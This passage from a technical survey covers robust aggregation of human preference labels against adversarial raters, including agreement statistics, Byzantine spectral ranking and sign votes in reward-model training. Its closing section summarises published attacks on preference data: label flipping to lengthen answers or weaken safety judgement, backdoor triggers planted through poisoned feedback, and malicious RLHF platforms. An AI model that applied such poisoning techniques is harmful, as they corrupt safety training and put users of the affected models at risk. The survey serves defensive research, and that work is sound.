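Agreement of 73% implies an accuracy of about 0.84 and a limit of 40% on omniscient adversaries. Agreement of 63% implies an accuracy of about 0.76 and a limit of 34%. The equation has a second solution, $1-p$, because raters who are wrong 76% of the time agree with each other as often as raters who are right 76% of the time. A developer therefore can't tell from agreement alone which kind of pool it has.

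*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that paid raters agreed with each other on which of two summaries was better 72% of the time. Researchers who also judged summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. They agreed 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, but their votes were no longer independent.

Recent agreement rates cover a similar range. For *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts spent over an hour per comparison on average and agreed 71% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), raters of chatbot responses reached nearly 80% agreement, above the more usual 60% to 75%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56% of the time, although all had passed attention checks.

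| What raters compared | Agreement | Implied $p$ | Limit on omniscient adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56% | 0.67 | 26% |
| Hardest summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) | 65% | 0.77 | 35% |
| Professional work (*GDPval*) | 71% | 0.82 | 39% |
| Typical summaries (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*) | 72% | 0.83 | 40% |
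| Chatbot responses (*TaP*) | almost 80% | 0.89 | 44% |

The implied values for *GDPval* and *TaP* are rough because the formula assumes two options, while raters could also declare a tie. The treatment of ties can change these values a great deal. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined MultiPref, a public dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 comparisons. With a tie counted as a label, the two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. Their agreement was therefore 49.9%, and the formula has no solution below 50%.

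Many such disagreements are mild. When five people rated 120 pairs of answers for *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of their disagreements were between one person who called a tie and another who picked a side. When both people picked a side, the average Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.68. If each side wins equally often, that corresponds to 84% agreement and a rater accuracy of 0.91. But leaving out ties also removes many close comparisons, which an attacker can reverse with the fewest votes.

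Filtering inflates agreement as well. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of 40,000 comparisons with three to five raters each. They calculated it after keeping the three most similar ratings of each comparison and discarding comparisons where even those differed widely. The filter accounts for part of the 0.89, so a developer who used that figure to estimate $p$ would overrate the individual raters.

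### Careless and inconsistent raters

Honest raters often change their choice when they judge the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 comparisons again in a second session and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A rater who reports a settled preference correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, would also repeat their choice 68% of the time. The researchers had already removed 151 of 972 judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs and other abnormal behaviour. Experts may be more consistent. In *SciArena* (2025), scientists' preferences between answers to research questions remained stable when they judged them again after at least two weeks.

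Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistency isn't random. If it were, it would lower $p$, and a larger panel could make up for it. They took pairs of very similar items scored by the same person and checked how often the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 20% of the pairs from PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations, and 36% of those from PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. Another scored two descriptions of the same sabotage of a nuclear reactor 100 and 0.

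In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may be mechanical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The lower scores still matter for a vote, because raters who lean the same way don't cancel out. On prompts where their lean is wrong, they unintentionally add votes to an attacker's total.

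Screening may not find inconsistent raters, either. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and neither demographic nor psychological traits predicted who would be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting these raters would produce a better reward model.

### When raters make the same mistakes

The threshold formula assumes that honest raters' errors are independent. The summarization study allows a small check on this. If its raters were 83% accurate and erred independently, a majority of three would be right 92% of the time, and agreement with a researcher would rise from 72% for a single rater to about 78% for the majority. It actually rose to 77%, so independence was a decent approximation there.

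In Jha's comparison of experts and crowdworkers, the two groups named opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items where both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers did too. Chance could account for most of this disagreement, since independent raters who are 80% accurate would produce opposite winners in about 11% of cases where both pairs are unanimous. This makes it harder to interpret the result as evidence that each group has errors of its own.

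The assumption that raters err independently clearly fails for AI raters. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven developers classified how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce less than one such case. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% for independent models with the same individual accuracy.

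Kohli measures the loss with a formula from survey statistics. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, they are worth

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. Twenty-five such models would be worth 2.4, and no number of them could reach 2.6. The result was almost the same, 2.0 votes, on a test where the models chose the better of two responses. Mixing developers hardly helped, since the three most correlated pairs each joined models from different companies. By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people shared errors too, but less.

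Shared errors make agreement a poor guide to accuracy. The AI judges in *TaP* agreed more than 90% of the time. At 90% agreement, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.95 and a limit of 47% adversarial raters, but judges who all favour the same wrong response can agree just as often.

Averaging over easy and hard comparisons also makes the limit on adversaries look too high. Suppose honest raters are right 95% of the time on half the comparisons and 60% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 78%, but they agree with each other 71% of the time, which the formula converts to an accuracy of 83% and a limit of 39% adversaries. On the hard half, adversaries win if they make up 17% of the raters.

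### What a larger panel adds

The limit applies to a very large group. In a panel of five, adversaries can win by chance even when their share is well below the limit. The table below shows how often the majority is right when honest raters have an accuracy of 0.75 and the developer draws each panel at random from a large pool.

| Adversaries in the pool | 1 rater | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
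|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 20% blind inverters | 65% | 76% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 20% omniscient | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 40% omniscient | 45% | 41% | 31% | 16% |

With 20% omniscient adversaries, increasing the panel from one rater to five improves the result by only eight percentage points. At 40%, above the 33% limit, a larger panel hurts because it makes the wrong answer more certain.

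Few preference datasets have enough raters per comparison to benefit much from a label vote. HelpSteer3-Preference has three to five, and MultiPref has four. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments of each pair, but for only 500 pairs. In PRISM, no two people rate the same item, so a label vote is impossible. Lambert estimates that human data costs a dollar or more per judgment, so 100,000 comparisons with 25 raters each would cost at least $2.5 million.

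### Using many answers from each voter

A label vote treats every comparison separately, so it can't distinguish a liar from an honest rater who made a mistake. A rater's answers to many related comparisons give more evidence of which one they are, and *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) uses those answers to rank objects when some raters are Byzantine.

Honest voters follow the Bradley–Terry model, preferring object $i$ to object $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$, where $w_i = e^{r_i}$ is the score of object $i$. The algorithm chooses random pairs of objects and has $k$ voters judge each pair. The Byzantine voters are omniscient adversaries who also know the algorithm.

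Rank Centrality, a standard ranking method, scores objects using a random walk among them. Each step picks a random rival of the current object and moves to it with a probability equal to the rival's share of the votes between the two. An object's estimated score is the share of time the walk spends there, which is larger for stronger objects.

Suppose two objects have scores of 0.75 and 0.25. Honest voters give the stronger one 75% of the votes, so the walker spends 75% of its time there, matching its score. If 20% of voters are Byzantine and always back the weaker object, the stronger one gets $0.8 \times 75\% = 60\%$ of the votes and a score of 0.60. Collecting more votes does not correct this error. Datar and colleagues prove that, for any constant share of Byzantine voters, there are true scores for which the error does not shrink to zero as the number of objects grows. The attackers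 can cause this without seeing the honest votes.

Their own algorithm removes suspicious voters before running Rank Centrality. For each object, it does the following:

1. It picks $k$ random voters and asks each to compare the object with all $d$ of its rivals.
2. It takes a pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each rival, and adds up each voter's answers with those signs.
3. It finds the median total and marks the voters whose totals are far from it.
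4. If it has marked more than a set number of voters, it removes them.
5. It repeats this for every possible pattern.

Suppose an object has 100 rivals and honest voters are right about each of them 75% of the time. One of the patterns counts every right answer as plus one and every wrong answer as minus one. Under this pattern, honest totals average 50 and mostly fall between 33 and 67, while a voter who always lies gets −100. The algorithm tries every pattern because this one can't be identified in advance. Honest voters are the majority, so the median stays among their totals. A Byzantine voter can avoid removal by lying less, but then does less damage. The algorithm does not remove small groups of outliers, since they can't move the result far and some may be honest.

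This filter can work with any share $\alpha$ of Byzantine voters below one half, even when honest voters are right only 60% of the time, an accuracy at which a simple majority would fail with 17% Byzantine voters. The proof requires a number of voters per pair that grows as $1/(1-2\alpha)^2$, so it needs nine times as many when 40% of voters are Byzantine as when 20% are.

Trying every pattern is slow because $d$ rivals have $2^d$ patterns. A faster version splits the rivals into small groups and runs in time proportional to the square of the number of objects. Its guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest, because the bound on the relative error falls extremely slowly as objects are added and is still above 200 for a million objects. The filter's cutoffs would also remove nobody unless there were at least about $10^{21}$ objects, so Datar and colleagues used looser cutoffs in their experiments.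 The proof doesn't cover these looser cutoffs.

The filter did help with the looser cutoffs. On 200 simulated objects, Rank Centrality's ranking was close to random once about 30% of voters always backed the weaker object. The limit from the simple threshold is similar, at 28%, because an honest voter picks the stronger object about 69% of the time on average when scores are spread evenly between 1 and 100, as they were here. The filter roughly halved the error in the scores, even under the attack that worked best against it, in which all the Byzantine voters followed one arbitrary ranking. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, with simulated attackers, the filter improved the scores in most cases but the order only a little, partly because five of the sushi had similar scores.

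Preference data rarely has the structure this method needs. Each voter has to compare one object with many others, but a typical prompt has only two responses. Most real datasets don't record who cast which vote, so Datar and colleagues used the sushi rankings. The method also assumes that all honest voters share one set of scores.

### Why no method works at one half

Datar and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can recover the scores reliably once Byzantine voters make up half of the total. In the proof, the honest half votes according to a set of scores $w$, and the Byzantine half pretends to hold a very different set, $w'$. The votes would look the same if the two halves swapped scores.

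An algorithm that receives only votes therefore behaves the same way in both situations. If it succeeded more than half the time in each, some of its answers would be close to both $w$ and $w'$, which is impossible when $w$ and $w'$ are far apart. A Byzantine majority is no easier to handle, because the surplus attackers can vote honestly and recreate the even split.

If half the raters prefer cautious answers and half prefer blunt ones, a developer can't tell from the labels which half is sincere. No median, filter or other rule that uses only the votes can solve this. The developer needs information from another source, such as a few raters it already has reason to trust.

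## Applying sign votes to raters instead of machines

Machines send gradients, but raters send labels, from which the developer computes gradients. A dishonest rater can therefore affect a sign vote only through labels and, in some settings, the texts they write. However, this difference also means that some of the assumptions behind the guarantees for machines do not hold for raters.

### What a flipped label does to a gradient

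Take a comparison between two responses. Let $\Delta$ be the first response's lead in score, and let $s$ be $+1$ if the rater prefers the first response and $-1$ if they prefer the second. The reward-model loss and the DPO loss can both be written as $-\log\sigma(s\Delta)$, and the gradient is

$$g = -\,\sigma(-s\Delta)\; s\;\nabla\Delta.$$

Here $\nabla\Delta$ gives the rate at which the lead grows as each parameter increases. The factor $\sigma(-s\Delta)$ is always positive, so the label $s$ alone determines whether the gradient points along $\nabla\Delta$ or against it. Flipping the label reverses the sign of the gradient on every parameter.

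Suppose the model already gives the first response a lead of 2, and $\nabla\Delta = (0.4, -0.1, 0.2)$:

| Label | Weight | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, first response better | 0.12 | (−0.05, 0.01, −0.02) |
| Flipped, second response better | 0.88 | (0.35, −0.09, 0.18) |

The two weights add up to 1, so the flip shifts the gradient by exactly $\nabla\Delta$ for any model trained with this loss. In log-linear DPO, the simplified version with fixed features, $\nabla\Delta$ equals the constant $\beta v$. Yang and colleagues use this constant shift, which they credit to an earlier paper.

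### When every rater judges the same comparison

If all raters judge one comparison, they share the same $\nabla\Delta$ and differ only in their labels. On parameter $i$, the sign vote gives

$$\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_m \operatorname{sign}(g_{m,i})\Big) = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_i\Delta)\cdot\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_m s_m\Big).$$

The last factor is the majority label, so the sign vote gives the same sign on every parameter as the gradient under that label. An attacker can change the vote only by changing the majority label, which flips the voted sign on every parameter at once.

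In this case, a sign vote offers no more protection than a label vote, which developers already use. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes training on the majority label as standard practice when a comparison has several annotators.

A sign vote also discards information that determines when ordinary training stops. If three of five raters prefer the first response, averaging their gradients raises that response's lead until the model gives it a 60% chance of winning, then stops. A sign vote keeps raising the lead by a full step each time, because the majority never changes. Training on the majority label also pushes the model towards certainty, but the steps shrink as the model's probability for that label rises.

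This difference matters for the 2018 theorem, which assumes that an honest vote is more likely than not to match the sign of the true gradient. If honest raters prefer the first response with probability $q$, the true gradient is

$$\big(\sigma(\Delta) - q\big)\,\nabla\Delta.$$

Suppose $q = 0.75$ and the model gives the first response a 90% chance. The model is overconfident, so the true gradient points towards lowering the first response's lead. But 75% of honest raters still vote to raise it. By the theorem's standard, their sign accuracy is 25% on every parameter, so adding honest raters makes the result worse. The assumption of symmetric noise fails here, as it did in the skewed example with values of 50 and −1.

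An overconfident model is a practical failure for a developer who wants the scores to reflect how divided people are, but it may not matter to one who only wants the popular answer to win. Neither developer can rely on the theorem.

Having each rater judge several comparisons can fix the problem. With three comparisons like this one, a single minority label outweighs the other two labels, and the honest vote matches the true gradient 58% of the time. With nine, it matches 92% of the time.

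### Combining each rater's comparisons first

The label vote and the sign vote can give different results when each rater judges several comparisons. Suppose three raters judge the same three comparisons, and the correct label for each comparison would raise a certain parameter. Raters A and B are honest but each mislabel one comparison, while C flips every label. Each comparison has an equally strong effect on the parameter.

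| | Comparison 1 | Comparison 2 | Comparison 3 | Rater's overall vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | raise | raise | lower | raise |
| Rater B | raise | lower | raise | raise |
| Rater C | lower | lower | lower | lower |
| Majority label | raise | lower | lower | |

The label vote gets two of the three comparisons wrong, so training on the majority labels lowers the parameter. The sign vote first combines each rater's comparisons, which cancels some of A's and B's mistakes, and then raises the parameter on a two-to-one vote. The sign vote does better here because all three comparisons bear on the same parameter.

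### When raters judge different comparisons

A sign vote can help even when each comparison has only one label, where a label vote can't. For example, suppose a reward model has two features, accuracy and length, with one parameter for each. Both parameters start at zero, and honest raters care only about accuracy. In each pair below, the first response is more accurate, and the third rater flips the label.

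| Rater | Difference in (accuracy, length) | Label | Gradient for accuracy | Gradient for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | honest | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | honest | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | flipped | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Vote | | | minus, 2–1 | plus, 2–1 |

Training steps against the gradient, so the accuracy parameter rises, as it should. The length parameter falls, but it would have risen if the third rater had been honest.

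Neither result is correct, since length doesn't matter to honest raters. Their votes on length differ only because they saw different pairs. But after this step the model penalises length as strongly as it rewards accuracy. If one response is more accurate than another by 1 but longer by 2, the model would score the less accurate one higher.

Averaging gives the same signs in this small example, but it does better than a sign vote when there are more raters. Suppose there are 100 honest raters, each equally likely to get a pair where the more accurate response is longer or shorter, and one attacker who always votes against length. Starting from zero, averaging moves the length parameter about 1% as far as the accuracy parameter, on average. With a sign vote, the attacker changes the result only when the honest raters tie on length, which happens 8% of the time. But the attacker then moves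 the length parameter a full step, so on average it moves 8% as far as the accuracy parameter.

The error can also build up. In this linear example, with one comparison per rater, the sign of a gradient depends on the label and the texts but not on the model's current scores, so honest raters cast the same votes however strong the length penalty becomes. Averaging is self-correcting because comparisons that the model now gets wrong gain weight and push the parameter back. A sign vote recovers some of this correction if each rater's gradient combines several comparisons, since the weights then affect the sign of the total.

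More comparisons also make honest votes more accurate when a feature does matter. Suppose honest labels favour the feature in only 55% of comparisons, and each comparison contributes a gradient of equal size. The table shows how often a rater's combined gradient has the right sign, and what share of omniscient adversaries a large vote could tolerate under the limit in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*.

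| Comparisons combined per rater | Sign accuracy | Limit on omniscient adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 9% |
| 11 | 63% | 21% |
| 67 | 79% | 37% |

These figures assume that honest raters share the same preferences. If they don't, some of their disagreement is real and more comparisons won't remove it.

### How far one rater can push

Much of the case for robust aggregation is that faulty or malicious machines can send enormous gradients. Raters usually can't, because in preference learning the developer computes the weight $\sigma(-s\Delta)$, which is always between 0 and 1.

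In the log-linear setting, Yang and colleagues assume that each response's feature vector has length at most 1, so $v$ has length at most 2. One flip therefore shifts the average gradient over $N$ comparisons by at most $2\beta/N$, and flipping 100 labels out of 10,000 shifts it by at most $0.02\beta$. The same property lets them identify the pairs whose flips could shift the gradient most and drop those pairs before training, a defence called Trim-K.

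Plain averaging is therefore less fragile with raters than with machines. Raters can still gain influence by submitting many comparisons. If they write the texts, they can also gain influence by finding pairs with a large $\nabla\Delta$, which has no fixed limit in a neural network. Their flipped labels also gain weight as the model improves.

Giving each rater one sign vote removes all three advantages within a single step. But a rater who submits one comparison then counts as much as one who submits hundreds, which makes opening many accounts more rewarding.

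Raters who supply only labels are also more constrained than the omniscient adversary in the theory, who chooses a sign for every parameter separately. A rater who labels one fixed comparison can produce only two patterns of signs, one the reverse of the other. Ten comparisons allow at most 1,024 patterns, very few for a model with billions of parameters. The limit for omniscient adversaries is therefore too pessimistic for such raters, though nobody seems to have calculated by how much.

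*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls a malicious annotator who can change only the labels arguably the most realistic kind of attacker. This limitation largely disappears if raters also write the prompts and responses, because each new text gives them a different $\nabla\Delta$ to use.

### What the developer needs

To use a sign vote, the developer must know which comparisons came from which rater. Some preference data doesn't include this information. In Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset that Yang and colleagues used, the labels come from Reddit upvotes. Each label already combines many people's votes, and the developer can't separate them.

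Other datasets do record who gave each rating. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset in which 3,603 people in five countries compared responses. The median person made 67 comparisons over 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249 conversations. PRISM also links ratings to people, so it would allow a sign vote even though no two people rated the same item.

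MultiPref allows both kinds of vote because it has four labels per comparison, from a pool of 227 annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025) used 9,846 MultiPref comparisons, or about 170 labels per annotator. About a quarter of the labels are ties, which give no direction, so roughly 130 per annotator remain. Keeping only one label per comparison would leave about 43 per annotator before removing ties.

Smaller samples can also leave too few comparisons per annotator. *ResponseRank*, which also needed to group comparisons by annotator, notes that picking comparisons at random could leave some annotators with only one. It therefore sampled annotators and kept all their comparisons. A developer running a sign vote would have to do the same.

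The vote also needs a separate gradient for each rater at every step. The main problem is the number of comparisons this requires. A vote among 100 raters with 67 comparisons each would use 6,700 comparisons for a single update, while preference training usually uses much smaller batches. Memory is less of a problem, because the developer can process raters one after another and keep a running count of the signs.

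One way round this is to let each rater vote with momentum, as the machines did in the ImageNet experiment, so that comparisons from earlier steps still count. But the developer would then have to store a running average for every rater. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, estimate that for a model of 7 billion parameters, an adapter (a small set of extra parameters trained in place of the whole model) could have about 168 million parameters and take up about 670 megabytes. Storing an average of that size for each of Community Alignment's 3,603 raters would take about 2.4 terabytes. The old gradients would also become less accurate as the model changed.

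Repeated labels cost money. At Lambert's lower estimate of a dollar per judgment, $100,000 buys one label for each of 100,000 comparisons or five labels for each of 20,000. The second option gives the developer four fifths fewer comparisons, and in the earlier example with 20% omniscient adversaries, five labels raised the share of correct results by only eight percentage points.

Many developers label more comparisons instead of collecting several labels for each one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used one dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeler, and could use only the small part with at least two labels. The main practical advantage of a sign vote over a label vote is that it doesn't need more than one label per comparison.

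### Buying tolerance with repeated work

Machines can also repeat each other's work. Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019) showed in *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* how much this can help a sign vote. They split the training data into as many parts as there are workers and give each part to several workers. For each parameter, a worker finds the sign of the gradient on each of its parts and sends the majority sign. The server then takes the majority of the workers' signs.

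With the right assignment, a corrupted worker can't change the result at all. For five workers, one of them corrupted, their method gives this arrangement:

| Worker | Parts of the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | all five |

Suppose three or more of the five parts favour plus. Workers 3, 4 and 5 all compute plus from this majority. Workers 1 and 2 can't both compute minus, because that would require a minus on part 1 and on at least two of parts 2, 3 and 4, and at most two parts can be minus. At least four workers therefore compute plus, and plus still wins if one message changes.

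This protection requires a lot of duplicated work. Each part goes to an average of 3.8 of the five workers, and to an average of 10.2 when there are 15 workers and three are corrupted.

Random assignment is cheaper but gives only a probable result. Here Sohn and colleagues' condition for a large number of workers is

$$1-\alpha > \frac{1}{2u},$$

where $u$ is a lower bound on how often an honest worker's message is correct. This is the same limit as for omniscient adversaries, with $u$ in place of $p$. Giving each worker more parts raises $u$, and so raises the share of corrupted workers that the vote can tolerate. In one example with 20% corrupted workers, they bound the chance of a wrong sign below 1% for 40 workers, but their formula has each worker handle about 24 of the 40 parts.

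Two or three copies of each part were enough to help. The researchers trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while the corrupted workers sent reversed signs. With three of nine workers corrupted, a plain majority vote took about 750 minutes to reach 79% accuracy and never reached 88%. Training reached 88% in 609 minutes with two copies and 394 minutes with three. Halving the batch for each part reduced the extra computation to between 25% and 50% and kept most of the benefit.

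The equivalent for raters is to give several people the same comparisons, but the exact guarantee doesn't carry over, because honest machines with the same data compute the same sign, while honest raters often disagree about the same comparison. Sohn and colleagues also assume that the workers are trustworthy and that attackers corrupt only their messages. With raters, the judgment itself may be false. This doesn't change the count, since the server receives a wrong sign either way, but the developer can't check the judgment by repeating a calculation.

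The reason repetition helps does carry over to raters. Repetition makes each honest vote more accurate, so fewer honest voters are needed to outvote an attacker. Asking each rater to judge more comparisons has the same effect, even if no other rater has judged them.

### The nearest experiments

No one appears to have published an experiment that runs a sign vote over individual parameters on preference data with adversarial raters. The closest studies either use preference data without attackers or include attackers but use other kinds of data.

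In the first group, Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO*, take a majority vote on one random direction at a time instead of one vote for each parameter. A round works as follows:

1. The algorithm picks a random direction $v$ and makes a second copy of the model with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small distance.
2. Both copies perform the task.
3. Raters say which copy did better.
4. The parameters move along $v$ if the majority prefers the changed copy, and the opposite way if it doesn't.

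Voting on every parameter this way would require a separate altered copy of the network for each parameter, which Zhang and Ying consider too difficult for neural networks. Their method assumes only that raters are more likely to prefer the better result and that this likelihood rises with the difference between the results, so it doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model.

The algorithm provably approaches a critical point, up to an error that depends on how well raters can tell two similar copies apart. For a model with $d$ parameters, the bound on the gradient grows with $\sqrt d$. The part of the bound due to a limited number of votes $N$ shrinks only as $1/N^{1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many votes.

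The experiments used 101 simulated raters to train simulated robots with networks of about 6,000 parameters. The raters followed the Bradley–Terry model in half of the tests, and in the rest their probability of preferring the better result rose linearly with the difference in reward. The table shows the average final reward, where higher is better. ZPG is a similar method that estimates the size of the reward difference by assuming the Bradley–Terry model.

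| Robot and type of rater | Majority vote | ZPG | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Bradley–Terry | 1,589 | 1,734 | 537 |
| HalfCheetah, linear | 1,542 | 1,346 | 305 |
| Hopper, Bradley–Terry | 3,055 | 3,079 | 1,250 |
| Hopper, linear | 3,006 | 2,831 | 1,213 |

The majority vote lost slightly when ZPG's assumption was correct and won when that assumption was wrong. So keeping only the direction of preferences can protect against a mistaken model of how raters choose. This differs from robustness to liars, since all 101 raters were honest.

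The settings allow a rough estimate of how many lying raters a panel could tolerate. For HalfCheetah with Bradley–Terry raters, a rater picks the better copy 71% of the time when the rewards differ by 300. By the simple threshold, a large panel could then tolerate about 30% omniscient adversaries. When the rewards differ by 100, the rater picks the better copy 57% of the time, and the panel could tolerate about 13%. The two copies become harder to tell apart as the model approaches a critical point, so a fixed group of attackers would gain influence late in training.

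In the second group, *FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025) uses almost the same kind of vote to fine-tune language models of up to 13 billion parameters. It does this with federated learning, where each participant, or client, keeps its data on its own device. All clients test the same random direction on their own data, and each reports in one bit whether a step in that direction would reduce the loss.

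To test attacks, they trained a 125-million-parameter model with five clients, one of which always reversed its vote. The majority vote scored higher than averaging on 10 of 11 language tasks, including 42.8 against 35.8 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The comparison isn't quite even, because the attacker sent random numbers under averaging instead of reversed ones. In a separate test on images with 25 clients, the majority vote still worked well with one or two attackers but began to perform worse with three. The language tasks used ordinary training data with known answers, so we can't infer much from them about raters who can honestly disagree.

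Federated DPO would be a natural place to try a sign vote, because each client already computes its own update. But Jiang and colleagues say there is little research on federated preference optimisation, and warn that clients may measure scores against different reference models. Different reference models change the weight of each comparison but not the direction in which its label pushes the model, so they can't change a sign vote if each client uses only one comparison. If a client uses several, the different weights can change the sign of its total update.

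In their small test, with five clients, 120 preference pairs and no attackers, the loss for federated DPO stayed at about 0.68 to 0.70 without shared updates to the reference model, close to the 0.69 of a DPO model that has learned nothing. Updating every client's reference model every four rounds lowered the loss to 0.62, compared with 0.42 when one developer held all the data.

*FedDetox* (2026) used federated DPO to train a model of 1.5 billion parameters across ten clients, and reversed the labels of some comparisons so that training favoured harmful answers. Its defence cleaned the data on each device and then averaged the updates as usual, so the experiment didn't test aggregation by vote.

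*Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) is closer to a label vote. It combines a crowd's labels for each comparison, either by majority vote or by estimating each rater's reliability and giving more reliable raters more weight. It treats raters who consistently differ from the majority as a minority group with different goals, not necessarily as attackers.

To test sign votes directly, a developer could take an existing dataset, either MultiPref or Community Alignment, flip all the labels of a chosen share of raters, and train one model with averaging and another with a sign vote. MultiPref would also allow a label vote. Jiang and colleagues propose a similar benchmark for federated training, in which perhaps 10% of clients are malicious and researchers measure performance only on the honest ones.

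## Published attacks on preference data

Researchers have shown since at least 2023 that corrupted comparisons can change how a language model behaves, often when only a few per cent of the data is corrupted. They ran these experiments on models they trained themselves, not on commercial products. In a typical study, researchers train one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then measure how often the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted (the attack success rate) and whether it still does well on ordinary tests. The second measurement shows how easily the attack could go undetected, because a developer would probably notice a model that had become worse at everything.

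### Shares of data and shares of raters

Attack studies usually report the share of comparisons that the attacker corrupts, but the guarantees for voting depend on the share of raters who are adversarial.

Suppose 1,000 raters label 100 different comparisons each, and someone flips 1% of the labels. Ten raters could do this by flipping every label they give, or 100 raters by flipping a tenth of theirs. If the developer doesn't cap the number of comparisons per account, one account that labels enough comparisons could do it alone.

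Taking a majority vote on each label widens the gap. Suppose five randomly chosen raters judge each comparison, honest raters always agree, and attackers always vote the opposite way. The attackers then decide a label only when at least three of the five raters are attackers. They would need to make up about 19% of all raters to corrupt 5% of the majority labels, and about 7% to corrupt 0.3%. They also couldn't choose which comparisons to corrupt, and the strongest label-flipping attacks depend on that choice.

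### Flipping labels

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested an early attack meant to make a language model's answers longer. Companies often charge by the token, a short piece of text, so longer answers cost more. They assumed that the attacker could reverse labels but not write any text. They flipped 5% of the labels in a publicly available safety dataset, trained a reward model on the result, and used that reward model to train LLaMA-7B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

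| | Clean data | Random flips | Chosen flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | | 57% | 73% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |

The random flips also favoured longer responses, so the difference between the last two columns comes from better selection of flips. The selected flips lengthened answers by 36% and damaged safety less than the random ones did. But harmful answers still rose by a third, which a careful developer might have noticed.

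The same study planted a backdoor using labels alone, by flipping them only where the prompt had a certain common feature. The poisoned model then gave longer answers than the clean one for 70% of prompts with the feature and 54% of prompts without it. So an attacker doesn't always need to write prompts to create a backdoor. However, a trigger that many honest prompts already contain is less useful to an attacker who wants to hide the behaviour.

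*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who want a reward model to score particular outcomes higher or lower. On safety data with LLaMA-7B, flipping 0.3% of the labels worked almost every time. The researchers also attacked reward models for simulated robots, Atari games and recommendations, where many attacks needed to flip between 1% and 10% of the labels. The best way to choose the flips varied by area, and simple methods often did as well as ones that needed much more computation. In the safety test, the poisoned reward model also changed the behaviour of language models trained with it.

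Wu and colleagues argue that checking labels by hand can't reliably expose such an attack, because a false label may look like an unusual preference. They suggest that an attacker could gain access by working as an annotator, bribing annotators, creating fake accounts or infecting users' devices.

An attacker can also confine the damage to one ability. *SAFER* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can interpret, to find features related to safety in a reward model. It then used those features to choose which 0.5% to 5% of labels to flip. The model became worse at judging safety, while at some of these levels its judgement of ordinary chat stayed close to that of an unpoisoned model. Choosing flips from reward scores alone was much less targeted. As poisoning rose from 0.5% to 5%, one model's safety score fell from 90 to 78, but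 its chat score fell from 89 to 58.

The attacker doesn't have to be a rater. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a malicious platform for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that finds comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels before training the reward model. A vote among raters can't stop this attack, because the platform can change the labels after the vote.

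### Writing new comparisons

An attacker who writes prompts can use a trigger that honest users are unlikely to type. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr added a trigger to prompts in a preference dataset and paired it with harmful responses. Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) report in *Best-of-Venom* that the trained model was more likely to bypass its safety training when the trigger appeared.

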